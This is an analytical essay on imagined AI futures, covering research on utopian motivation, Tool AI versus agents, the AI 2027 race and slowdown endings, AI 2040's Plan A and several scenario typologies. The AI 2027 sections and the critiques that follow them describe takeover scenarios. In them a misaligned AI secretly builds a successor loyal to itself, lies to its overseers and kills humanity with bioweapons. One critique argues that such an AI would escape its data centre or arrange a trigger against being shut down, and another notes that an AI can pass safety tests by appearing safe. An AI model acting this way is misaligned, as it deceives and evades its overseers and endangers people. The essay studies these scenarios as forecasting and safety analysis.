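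The premise that hopeful visions of the future are scarce was easier to defend a few years ago. Someone helping to redesign the program's website complained in a comment under *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the community there was good at identifying threats but rarely said what to aim for. Since then, contests have collected thousands of entries, and the AI Futures Project, best known for a story of disaster, has published what Astral Codex Ten calls "a wish list, a positive vision". Hopeful visions are no longer scarce, but detailed accounts of who pays, who governs and how society got there remain so, which means the premise holds better for AI Pathways than for the meme prize.

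Psychologists have tested the premise about motivation, with mixed results. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of how imagining an ideal society affects people's engagement with their real one. People who scored higher on utopian thinking showed a stronger wish to change society, more criticism of it, and more compensation, which means escaping into the imagined society and leaving the real one alone. That was a correlation, but in an experiment, prompting people to think about utopia consistently raised their intentions to criticise and change society. The remaining study gave evidence that this effect works through mental contrasting, in which people picture the ideal society and then compare their own with it.

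It is easier to form an intention than to act on it, however. *What could be?*, a later study of utopian visions, cites work by Bird, Thomas and colleagues in which utopian thinking left supporters of climate justice less exhausted but did not affect their collective action.

Research on personal goals is more discouraging. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) distinguished expectations, which are judgements that a desired future is likely, from fantasies, which are pleasant thoughts and images of it. They followed graduates looking for work, students with a crush on someone, students facing an exam and patients about to have a hip replaced, and measured effort and performance weeks or months later. In general, people with positive expectations tried harder and did better, while those with positive fantasies tried less and did worse.

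People who were already going to do badly may have fantasised more. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) tested this by inducing fantasies in four experiments and measuring energy with physiological and behavioural indicators. Positive fantasies left people with less energy than negative fantasies, neutral fantasies or fantasies that questioned the desired future. The drop was larger when the fantasy concerned a more pressing need. If that carries over to AI, a picture of a perfect 2035 would relax the people most worried about AI more than anyone else.

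The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. Oettingen also studied mental contrasting, in which people set a wish against present reality, and found that it commits them to a goal in line with their expectations of success. It energizes people to pursue the goal when those expectations are high, but produces little commitment when they are low. The course worksheet comes fairly close to this technique because it asks for an obstacle and an immediate action as well as a vision, while a meme has little room for the obstacle or the action.

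The type of utopia also matters, and the evidence is awkward for anyone promoting high-tech futures. *Greens or space invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, compared ecological and science-fiction utopias. According to Fernando's summary in the conference proceedings *Project Earthrise*, people who wrote about a green utopia became more motivated to change their society, while people who wrote about a science-fiction one did not. They also saw the green society as warmer, more peaceful and more democratic. Part of the effect came from self-efficacy, the feeling that one can make a difference.

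Based on this evidence, d/acc should motivate ordinary readers more than Tool AI does, because a town can start a microgrid but can't decide how much agency an AI lab gives its next model. However, none of these experiments tested AI scenarios, and Foresight also writes for policymakers, researchers and funders. A funder who finds a promising project in AI Pathways might do more for the future than a thousand slightly more motivated readers, and we can learn little about that kind of impact from laboratory studies of motivation.

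### Would competition allow a world of tools?

A motivating picture of the future is useful only if people can reach that future. Both pathways avoid AGI agents, systems that pursue goals on their own across many kinds of work. But a company that uses only AI tools has to pay people to direct them, so a rival whose agents need no direction can undercut it. Governments face the same pressure from other governments.

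*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, estimates the economic stakes by comparing two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI can copy itself and do tasks on its own at least as well as humans. By 2045, Agent World's economy is three times as large as Tool World's. If the two economies are the same size in 2025 and the difference in their growth rates is constant, Agent World's is already about 70% larger by 2035, when AI Pathways ends.

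These are deliberately extreme cases, and Agent World assumes that someone has made autonomous AI safe. Foresight's Tool AI world, with its robot fleets, would probably lose less than Tool World does. But the incentive exists even if people only believe that agents will be safe enough, and part of the market has already moved to agents. Astral Codex Ten credits *AI 2027* with predicting that coding agents would quickly take over in early 2026. Whether coding agents count against the Tool AI pathway depends on how closely programmers supervise them.

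Erkers gave a partial reply under the launch post. The report had said that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. A commenter found this surprising because only one of 39 votes in a survey they had run on the same forum was for banning AI agents. Erkers answered that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to a permanent one. An interim solution "preserves option value" because society can still build AGI later, once it has absorbed the tools and prepared properly.

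This shortens the time everyone must hold back but doesn't explain what would make them do so. A temporary limit may even be harder to keep, because a developer who expects AGI to become legal in 2036 has good reason to prepare for it in 2034.

Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the Tool AI pathway, proposes closing the "Gates" to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence while building many other forms of AI in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. In a 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he argues for legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. If developers had to pay for the harm their autonomous systems cause, agents would cost more to sell and tools could compete with them. A country that adopted such a rule alone would risk losing business to countries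 that had not, so the Tool AI pathway needs an international agreement well before 2035.

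## What worlds do AI 2027 and AI 2040 end in?

The companies in *AI 2027* face the same pressure to replace tools with agents, and they give in to it. By October 2027 the leading American AI company, the fictional OpenBrain, depends on an AI named Agent-4 for most of its research. Its safety team finds signs, but no proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned and has goals of its own. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

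*AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025. Its five authors wrote the race ending first, and they explain in the introduction that they kept asking what would happen next without aiming for a particular outcome. They then went back to the vote and wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted a more hopeful one. It starts from the same misaligned AI and follows the route they thought most likely to leave humans in control, though they didn't necessarily think it was likely.

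### The race ending

After the vote to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to much of the American government. Life improves quickly, with friendlier politics and a booming economy. AI 2027 describes the holiday season of 2027 as a time of great optimism, and probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.

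OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Meanwhile the United States and China fill lightly regulated special economic zones with robot factories and arm against each other. In 2029 they make peace by replacing both countries' AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, supposedly designed to help both nations flourish. But the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and they have designed Consensus-1 as a compromise between their own goals.

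By the end of 2029 most diseases have cures and nobody is poor. The Dow Jones, an index of American share prices, has passed one million. Some people still go through the motions of their old jobs, while others live on a luxurious basic income and spend their time on entertainment more exciting than any before it. People now mock those who used to warn about AI. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but each week without an attack makes people trust them more.

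Consensus-1 waits only because waiting improves its chances. By mid-2030 it has covered prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and humans are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

The last scene in *AI 2027* takes place around 2035. Laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves sit in office-like rooms, where they look at readouts all day and approve of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Both the research and the constant approval follow from the scenario's account of how Agent-4 got its goals, in which training rewarded it for successful research and for looking good to the people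 who judged it.

### Could anyone fight back?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who contributed to AI Pathways, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. He argues that a civilisation that can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and has nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030, should also be able to stop a virus.

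Buterin estimates that fairly ordinary measures might greatly slow the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut it by a factor of 4, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together that is a factor of 18, which he thinks would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Sensors that read the genes of unfamiliar viruses would make it hard to release one unnoticed. Humans wouldn't have to win such a war outright, because an AI that already held a powerful position would have reason not to attack if the attack had a good chance of even partly failing.

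These defences would fail if Consensus-1 controlled the local authorities that ran them, could hack them all at once, or had persuaded people that the defences were unnecessary. Buterin thinks all three are avoidable. Developers with the same bug-finding AI as the attackers can fix flaws before releasing their code, and people can have personal AIs that warn them about manipulation.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the race ending nobody is left to build these defences. Humans never learn to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the second-strongest AI is no more on their side than the strongest. OpenBrain's AIs could fund plenty of showy defence projects while neglecting the few that would stop them, and people would disagree about whether the gaps were sinister. He compared this with OpenAI, which in his view neglects reforms that would limit its power, and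 too few people object to make it change.

Another commenter, Tom Davidson, was more hopeful. He argued that OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask human experts to list the most promising defences and become suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but in his story the leadership trusts it and only a few junior employees are worried. He also conceded that a real takeover would probably look more like a messy war than a clean strike, and said the team had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple.

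Buterin and Kokotajlo therefore disagree less about viruses than about how many independent AIs there will be in 2030 and whom they will serve. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. *AI 2027* depicts such a world, so his objection casts more doubt on how neatly the massacre would go than on the outcome. It is stronger as an argument against letting any one company or country get that far ahead, even with good intentions, and Kokotajlo largely agreed with him on this.

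### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in outside safety researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. They replace it with a series of AIs whose reasoning humans can follow, at least at first. By April 2028 they have Safer-4, which is superintelligent and, as far as anyone can tell, follows its instructions.

The instructions come from a committee of ten to twenty people, about half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. By then the government has made the other leading American AI companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. The 2028 election is fair because enough committee members choose to let both main parties use Safer-4's advice equally, partly out of idealism and partly because they fear a whistleblower. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President, a presidential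 candidate, gives no details and mentions a group of national security experts.

AI 2027 describes ordinary life in 2028 with nearly the same paragraph in both endings, changing only the AI's name and a few details. People lose their jobs, but AIs in government handle the change so well that nobody minds. The repetition is probably deliberate, and it makes the point about alignment effectively, because someone living in 2028 couldn't tell from prosperity alone whether the AI was about to save them or kill them.

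In 2029 there is fusion power, cities are clean and safe, and a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Inequality still grows enormously as billionaires become trillionaires, and scarce goods such as Manhattan penthouses become even less affordable. Even the richest tycoon ranks below the few people who control the AIs. Nearly all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, much as some poor countries get theirs from oil. Many people settle into consumption, while others turn to religion or reject consumerism.

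Peace with China depends on a deal in which China's misaligned AI betrays its own government. In exchange for a share of the resources in space, it lets Safer-4 do almost anything on Earth, including replacing China's government with an American puppet state. The White House knows about the deal, but Beijing doesn't. The story ends with a superintelligent surveillance system, a world government led by the United States, and people settling space.

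Buterin calls this ending a utopia "from the US perspective". Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, more harshly describes its outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By that description, this ending is the oligarchy.

### How many miracles does it need?

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, considers even the slowdown ending far too optimistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his personal view, Harms argues that the race ending is the only realistic path and that the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

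One of them is that Agent-4 stays in its data centre. *AI 2027* argues that an AI that seems loyal will soon get to design its successor, so it has no reason to escape. Harms answers that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027* and will know that a committee may shut it down, so it would escape as a precaution or arrange for something to happen if anyone switched it off. It might also campaign for legal personhood, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might gladly host it in return for its help.

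Harms also doubts that leaders like Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. In Harms's view, they are used to managing people and would ask for better oversight, when the problem calls for a fundamentally different kind of mind. If one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and if both stopped, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to a third country. Harms finds the calm election implausible and expects fights over oligarchy and over whether owning an AI is slavery.

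A more technical worry is that rebuilding an AI until it appears safe, as the researchers do, can select for AIs that are good at appearing safe. Passing the tests would then be weak evidence of safety. The story partly reflects this problem, since AIs wrote most of the safety case for Safer-4 and the human researchers know they have only one chance to be right.

The team says the slowdown ending was neither a plan nor a claim about what was likely. Harms accepts this and calls the ending an exercise in hope, which is fine as long as readers know it. But the point about escape also applies to the race ending, where Agent-4 waits for a vote that it would have lost if two people had changed sides, and wins. An AI clever enough to take over the world would presumably notice how close the vote was. If Harms is right, both endings err at the same point, and the choice that separates them comes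 too late to matter much.

Harms would also change the end of the race story, because a superintelligence with no rivals wouldn't need a plague. It could stop using humans and domesticate them. Harms thinks the comparison with corgis probably doesn't go far enough.

### The world of AI 2040

The team's recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, four of whom also wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander wrote some of the text but left his name off, partly so he could discuss it more freely.

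In this story, the American president proposes a deal to China in the late 2020s, when superintelligence is expected in 2030. The two countries slow AI development together, let each other inspect their data centres and make their AI research public. Other countries join later and get a share of the benefits. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses development at AIs that match or beat top human experts. Developers keep these AIs under tight security and constant monitoring while the AIs help to solve alignment.

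Society still changes quickly during the pause. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Because the AIs are cheap and fast, and their population doubles once or twice a year, economies could grow at almost any speed. Governments therefore cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting and trading computing power.

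The cap is partly meant to keep the peace. Alexander explains that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could easily crush China. Even with the cap, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement. At one doubling a year, that takes between seven and eight years, so growth has to stay near the cap for most of the decade.

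In the interview, Kokotajlo described people who have lost their jobs living on the citizen's dividend and feeling incredibly wealthy, because robots make almost everything cheaply. Many live in apartment buildings that robots built within the past few years. Social life is harder to predict, but he expects today's political factions to disappear and new ideologies to replace old ones, many of them based on ideas that AIs came up with. Humans still think at their usual speed, which slows all this down, but they spend their days talking to assistants that think a hundred times faster. By his account, the change would seem rapid to the humans and like "hidebound tradition" to the AIs.

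Power is much less concentrated than in the slowdown ending, and no single committee owns the only superintelligence. Companies in several countries reach the same level of AI and then stop there, so they compete to sell similar products and have to disclose what values they have trained into their AIs.

Around 2040, once experts are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power by force. Humans still make policy, but the AIs will refuse to help with a coup or an unprovoked nuclear attack. The AIs then build superintelligence almost immediately. Alexander says this speed is only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, humanity should give them that time.

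The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which Rodriguez and Cox compare to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures imply about a 4–17% chance that the world follows something like the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. He expects that nobody will solve the alignment problem in time.

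One political reason for doubt is that a government that had come to fear AI companies might take them over. A reader of the announcement argued that the government has the legal powers to do so, that the public dislikes the companies, and that a candidate who promised a takeover would beat one who promised a complicated treaty. The reader cited the United States' former ban on alcohol as evidence that drastic measures are possible. The same team had already imagined something similar in the slowdown ending, where the President uses emergency powers to merge the American AI projects, which leads to the small ruling committee. A takeover could therefore turn Plan A's world into the one the plan was meant to avoid.

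### Who gets the galaxies?

The epilogue of *AI 2040* divides space among everyone alive. One reader estimates that each person would get about a ten-billionth of everything humanity can ever reach. Universal rights forbid slavery and torture. People can sell their shares, perhaps after a waiting period. One proposal reserves 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically.

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticizes this future, though its author would be grateful for it and ranks it above at least 95% of the outcomes they expect. The critique objects to letting people exchange galaxies for property on Earth, because those who were rich when AGI arrived would then end up owning most of space permanently. The epilogue acknowledges this and treats it as tolerable, since even the poorest will be rich by the standards of 2026.

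The critic replies that at this scale more wealth means a longer life, whereas on Earth much of it goes on luxuries that soon stop mattering. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and minds need energy to keep running. Someone with one galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand, because of how much money people happened to have in the 2020s or 2030s. There is also a precedent in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

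The critic proposes forbidding sales, or handing out space in stages so that later generations can correct earlier mistakes. A commenter noticed that people could exploit the stages by copying themselves to claim more. The critic suggested counting all of a person's copies as one person.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's Alignment Forum announcement had the opposite worry, that hardly anyone would be able to sell. If everyone suddenly owned billions of stars, there wouldn't be enough money in the world to buy more than a small part of them. This would largely remove the problem of inequality, but it would leave huge regions of space to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another commenter feared that such people would ask their AIs to keep them faithful forever. Once one believer had done so, others would follow to prove their devotion, and values that used to change over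 centuries would stay fixed for as long as the stars lasted.

Another commenter doubted that many settlers would stay equally dogmatic for thousands of years, and pointed out that letting people live by their own beliefs has historically worked better than fighting over them. But nobody in history could order a superintelligence to stop their descendants from changing their minds. The commenter also suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up, which would address the problem more directly.

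One of the scenario's authors answered a related question about how to define torture or slavery for unfamiliar kinds of mind. The author wrote that the AIs may be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, and that in practice humanity should mostly leave these problems to the AIs. The epilogue gives specific rules only to show what a solution could look like. The author agreed that making AIs that good at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

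This answer defends the plan but makes the epilogue less useful as a picture of a world. If the AIs will decide how to divide space, the auctions and the altruism prize are just examples, and the scenario actually ends with humanity asking a superintelligence what to do. The critic of permanent inequality would still object to the examples, because policymakers read these documents and may come to see the outcomes they describe as acceptable.

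Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* argues that expecting property rights to survive superintelligence, so that company shares could one day buy moons and galaxies, shows a lack of imagination. Shares have value only while whoever holds power respects them. In Plan A, aligned AIs respect them, so the epilogue depends on everything before it having gone right.

### A future that humans own but don't run

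L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* ends differently, with humans losing control of the world because competition gradually makes them unnecessary. This happens even though AI companies learn to control their AIs' goals in time, no AI rebels, and no committee takes over.

Around 2030, office workers in rich countries mostly approve decisions that AIs have already made. Companies rarely fire them, because firing causes trouble and the companies are profitable anyway, but they don't hire young people either. Robots come next, and in 2033 an American law gives local people licences to run robot services, in order to protect small businesses. A man in Prescott, Arizona, uses a government loan to buy ten plumbing robots and becomes a business owner who does almost no work. Well-connected families soon get most of the licences, and marrying into one becomes a common way to get ahead.

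Poor countries do much worse. Their governments no longer need workers or human soldiers, so they have little reason to look after anyone. North Korea lets much of its population starve. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban AI and robots. China's Communist Party, after an internal struggle, promises that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese with a decent standard of living and the freedom to have children.

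By 2040 robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people. Americans no longer have to die of old age, and the United States and China have divided up the solar system. People at the top still own everything on paper, but they don't understand what their AIs are doing and have no reason to stop them while their wealth keeps rising. Governments struggle to spend even 1% of their resources on humans, but the economy is growing so fast that this will soon be enough to keep everyone comfortable.

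A commenter thought that AI progress seemed to slow mysteriously around 2030, and that a world with superintelligence would become far stranger much sooner. The author replied that the AIs keep getting smarter, but people hardly notice because experiments, factories and raw materials hold the AIs back. These limits are the main difference from *AI 2027*, where superintelligence transforms the economy within about two years.

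Another reader asked why humans need to understand the world if their AIs are fully helpful. In the story, each AI obeys its owner, but nobody controls what happens when they all compete. An owner who tells an AI to go slower, or to spend more on people, falls behind one who doesn't. Alignment alone can't fix that, but Plan A's cap on growth might, because a country that knows its rival can't outgrow it is free to keep spending on its people.

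## How are the possible outcomes sorted into types?

*AI 2027*, *AI 2040* and *A History of the Future* each follow one or two worlds closely. Typologies instead divide all the outcomes into a handful of types and describe each briefly, so that a planner can check whether any important kind of future is missing.

### Building a two-by-two matrix

Outcomes are usually sorted with a scenario matrix, a grid that crosses two or more uncertainties. Suppose a finance ministry wants to know where its citizens' income will come from in 2040. It lists the relevant uncertainties, scores each for importance and unpredictability, crosses the two highest-scoring ones, and writes a story for each of the four cells. The scores below are invented.

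| Uncertainty | Importance (1–5) | Unpredictability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Will most people share in the profits from AI? | 5 | 5 |
| Will the leading AI companies be at home or abroad? | 5 | 4 |
| Will AI take over most paid work? | 5 | 2 |
| How old will the population be? | 3 | 1 |
| Which party will be in office? | 2 | 5 |

The first two become the axes. The ministry is confident that AI will take over most paid work, so all four stories assume this. The ministry leaves out the election, whose result is unpredictable but would change little.

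If the companies are at home and most people share the profits, the state taxes the companies and pays a dividend. If they are at home but their owners keep the profits, the country is rich but most of its people are not. If the companies are abroad, citizens either live on payments that a foreign government could stop, or get nothing while wages and tax revenue fall. The ministry can now test policies against these four cells. A tax on domestic AI profits would raise almost nothing in the two cells where the companies are abroad, while a public fund that buys foreign AI shares would help in both.

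The scores are opinions, and a different committee might choose other axes. The axes also need to be fairly independent. If countries with their own AI companies nearly always shared the profits and other countries never did, two of the four cells would describe worlds that rarely occur.

### Peter Frase's four futures

Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine Jacobin, used such a grid to ask what might follow capitalism. His essay for the magazine, *Four Futures* (2011), which he later expanded into a book, assumes that automation keeps advancing in every case, so it plays the same part as the third row in the ministry's table. Frase explains the two axes in *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, an interview published by the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung. One is whether society has mostly overcome scarcity and resolved the ecological crisis. The other is whether people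 are still sharply divided by class or have become roughly equal.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Under communism, people need to do very little work to survive, and everyone benefits. Rentism has the same machines, but an elite owns the patents and charges for access. The New Statesman considers rentism the closest of the four to the present and cites Frase's suggestion that some human jobs might survive there because powerful people enjoy having power over others. Under socialism, natural limits are still tight, so the state rebuilds infrastructure and shares out the risks and rewards fairly. Under exterminism, as Szetela summarises it, the rich no longer need workers, the poor are only a danger to them, and killing the poor is easier than repressing them forever.

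Frase calls these "ideal types", the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified models, and he built them by exaggerating tendencies that already exist. One of his axes, ecological limits, is partly a fact about the planet, but he says that political struggle will decide the other, who benefits from automation. His grid is therefore also an argument for taking part in that struggle.

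Both axes also concern relations among humans, or between humans and nature, so none of the four futures depends on whether the machines have goals of their own. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with its trillionaires and its small ruling committee, fits rentism quite well. The race ending fits none of the four, because by 2030 there are no social classes left to compare.

### What the grid leaves out

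*The End Is Always Near*, a review of Frase's book in The New Inquiry, objects that his scheme leaves out an infinite number of futures that vary along other axes. Each yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible worlds, so *n* questions give 2ⁿ worlds and ten give 1,024. A planner who lists ten such uncertainties and crosses two of them in a grid gets four cells with 256 worlds in each. Writing one story per cell then covers only 4 of the 1,024 worlds.

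The author still has to settle the other eight questions while writing, and often does so without noticing. A story set in 2040 has to include either war or peace, and either obedient or disobedient AIs, even if neither question is on an axis. A reader can't tell which details follow from the axes and which the author picked. If all four stories happen to assume peace, the planner hasn't tested any plans against war.

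The figure of 1,024 exaggerates the loss, because some combinations are impossible and others hardly differ. For example, the distribution of income makes no difference if everyone is dead. Nobody could use a thousand stories anyway, so any practical set has to drop most of them, and the choice of questions matters more than the number of cells.

### The questions behind Tegmark's twelve scenarios

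Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, described a longer list of twelve outcomes in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in one line. The outcomes differ mainly in whether superintelligence exists and who controls it, whether humans survive, and whether any surviving humans are free.

| | People live freely | People live under control | People die out |
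|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans control a superintelligence** | Enslaved God | Enslaved God | (none) |
| **AIs are in charge** | Gatekeeper, Protector God | Benevolent Dictator, Zookeeper | Conquerors, Descendants |
| **Nobody is in overall charge** | Libertarian Utopia | (none) | (none) |
| **There is no superintelligence** | Egalitarian Utopia, Reversion | 1984 | Self-destruction |

Enslaved God appears twice because the humans who confine the AI can use its technology to do good or harm. In Libertarian Utopia, property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, superintelligences and uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Egalitarian Utopia abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income, and it has no superintelligence, according to the German edition of Tegmark's book. In 1984, a human surveillance state permanently bans certain AI research. In Reversion, people return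 to living much like the Amish. In Self-destruction, humans drive themselves extinct with nuclear or biological weapons before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Some placements are debatable. The Gatekeeper exists only to prevent a second superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can, so people are free, though technology never advances past that point. The Protector God preserves people's *feeling* that they control their destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Someone who thinks freedom requires actual control would move it one column to the right.

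Scenarios that share a cell differ mainly in how people feel about their situation. Most people under the Benevolent Dictator approve of its strict rules, while the Zookeeper's humans lament their fate. The Conquerors get rid of humanity by a method humans can't understand. The Descendants also replace humanity, but people see them as worthy children and accept the end. Sorting by power alone would merge each of these pairs, and Tegmark has good reason to keep them apart if he wants readers to decide which future they prefer.

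The empty cells are a more serious problem. No scenario in Tegmark's list shows humans destroying themselves with a superintelligence that does exactly what they ask. None shows many AIs coexisting with humans under fair rules and gradually leaving them with no influence, although *A History of the Future* describes a world close to this. In every scenario on the list where a superintelligence ends badly for humanity, it has taken charge, but people could also lose their place without anyone taking it from them.

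### Which society did readers prefer?

Tegmark's institute ran an online survey to go with the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take it. They said which of the twelve societies they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious and whether life should spread into the cosmos.

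The survey was open to anyone online, and the page that invited people to take it also advertised the book, so the 14,866 respondents were people who had come across a book about superintelligence and cared enough to answer questions about it. With a random sample of that size, each percentage would probably be within about 0.8 points of the figure for the whole population, but collecting more responses in the same way would not correct this survey's bias. The results describe an interested readership in 2017, several years before most people had used a capable AI system.

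The format can also split supporters among similar options, so that a less popular but more distinctive option comes first. The names aren't neutral either. Few people would choose to own an "Enslaved God", but more would probably choose the same arrangement if it were called "superintelligence under human control".

### Dator's four piles

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, derived his types from futures that other people had imagined. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recalls that he first wanted to predict the one true future, but gave up because he kept finding incompatible predictions that all made sense on their own premises. He then collected images of the future from corporate plans, laws, politicians' speeches, science fiction, opinion polls, his students and the last chapters of books, and found that nearly all of them fell into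 four groups.

Jim Dator sorts possible futures into four types: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Continued growth is the official view of almost every modern government. Collapse covers any breakdown, whatever its cause, that ends in extinction or a less developed society. FoAM's *four generic futures* describes a disciplined society as one organised around survival, conservation, fair distribution and fundamental values, and a transformational society as one that changes through technology, perhaps into something no longer human. *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009) notes that Dator had used these four types for three decades.

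In Dator's workshops, each group is given a future and told to accept it without arguing about whether it could happen: "Love it, because you can't leave it." The group first works out what most people would do all day, which of today's worries have gone and which new ones have replaced them. It then judges how likely and how desirable the world is, and names five things to do now to bring about the good parts and five to prevent the bad ones. Dator insists that none of the four futures is a best or worst case, since even collapse has winners and some people would welcome the end of the economic rat race.

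This method covers what people imagine better than a grid does, because its categories came from real examples, but it may miss futures that nobody has imagined. Dator also excludes from the count the belief that nothing will change and the belief that the future is in God's hands.

His claim that all four are equally probable in the long run is harder to accept. If someone counted human extinction and a new dark age as separate types, there would be five, and the same reasoning would lower the chance of continued growth from 25% to 20% even though nothing in the world had changed. Equal probabilities make sense as a workshop rule, since they stop a group from neglecting the futures it dislikes, but they don't estimate how likely each future is.

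Post-AGI worlds are spread unevenly across Dator's types. Most of the worlds in the 2022 contest, and both endings of *AI 2027*, belong under transformation, so the scheme barely distinguishes them. Its advantage is that it includes discipline, in which a society deliberately limits itself. People who read about AI are less familiar with this outcome than with growth, disaster and technological wonder. The pause in *AI 2040* and the Foresight Institute's Tool AI pathway are two of the few detailed examples of it.

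In his 2013 address *Four images of the future*, Dator argued that thinking about any future must take account of changes in energy, the economy, the environment and government. Frase makes the environment one of the two axes of his grid. Tegmark's list includes climate only as a possible cause of the Self-destruction outcome.

### How policy institutes build their sets

The scenario sets that think tanks write for governments cover a nearer future and use a more elaborate method. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its scenarios with two variables: whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates development or many compete. It has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), one more than the four combinations of these variables, and each scenario has two endings.

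The numbers don't match because the two variables only help readers navigate the set. The Centre for Future Generations built the set using morphological analysis, a method for combining many uncertainties. The team started with 25 factors that could change an important policy or investment decision. It kept the nine that were most causally independent, including automated AI research, alignment methods that still work on very capable systems, a clear front-runner and a binding international agreement. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations, compared with more than 33 million for all 25. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types.

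The team then changed the types in response to comments from twenty outside experts. It had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but it added a second ending in which the rivals avoid direct conflict and the world stays divided. It considered giving each scenario a probability but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take every path seriously.

This procedure is more open than picking two axes, and the team published its reasons for dropping each factor. It dropped job loss because that depends on how autonomous AI systems are. It dropped public backlash because backlash acts through other events, by making an end to the scaling of AI models or an international agreement more likely. It dropped widespread belief that AIs are conscious because this mostly affects whether countries reach an agreement and what it contains. These cuts are sensible for choosing causes,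 but they bias the result by removing much of what a person living in the resulting world would notice. The centre acknowledges that it left out most day-to-day disruption.

The team also left out worlds where powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It didn't consider such worlds unlikely, but thought the ones with misuse were more useful to policymakers. Excluding this combination of answers to two of the nine questions removes 128 of the 512 possible combinations. A reader who assumed the finished set covered every possibility would wrongly conclude that open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

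The centre took one of its models from RAND, whose *Emerging Technology Beyond 2035* ties groups of technical breakthroughs to particular military and geopolitical events so that planners can test a path of AI development against an outside shock. In the centre's Hot War ending, the shock is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that disrupts chip supplies and slows the growth of computing power. RAND's Tool World and Agent World are much simpler. They differ only in how independent AI is, which makes it feasible to estimate the gap between their economies. But with a single variable, RAND can't show who owns the extra wealth or which country has it.

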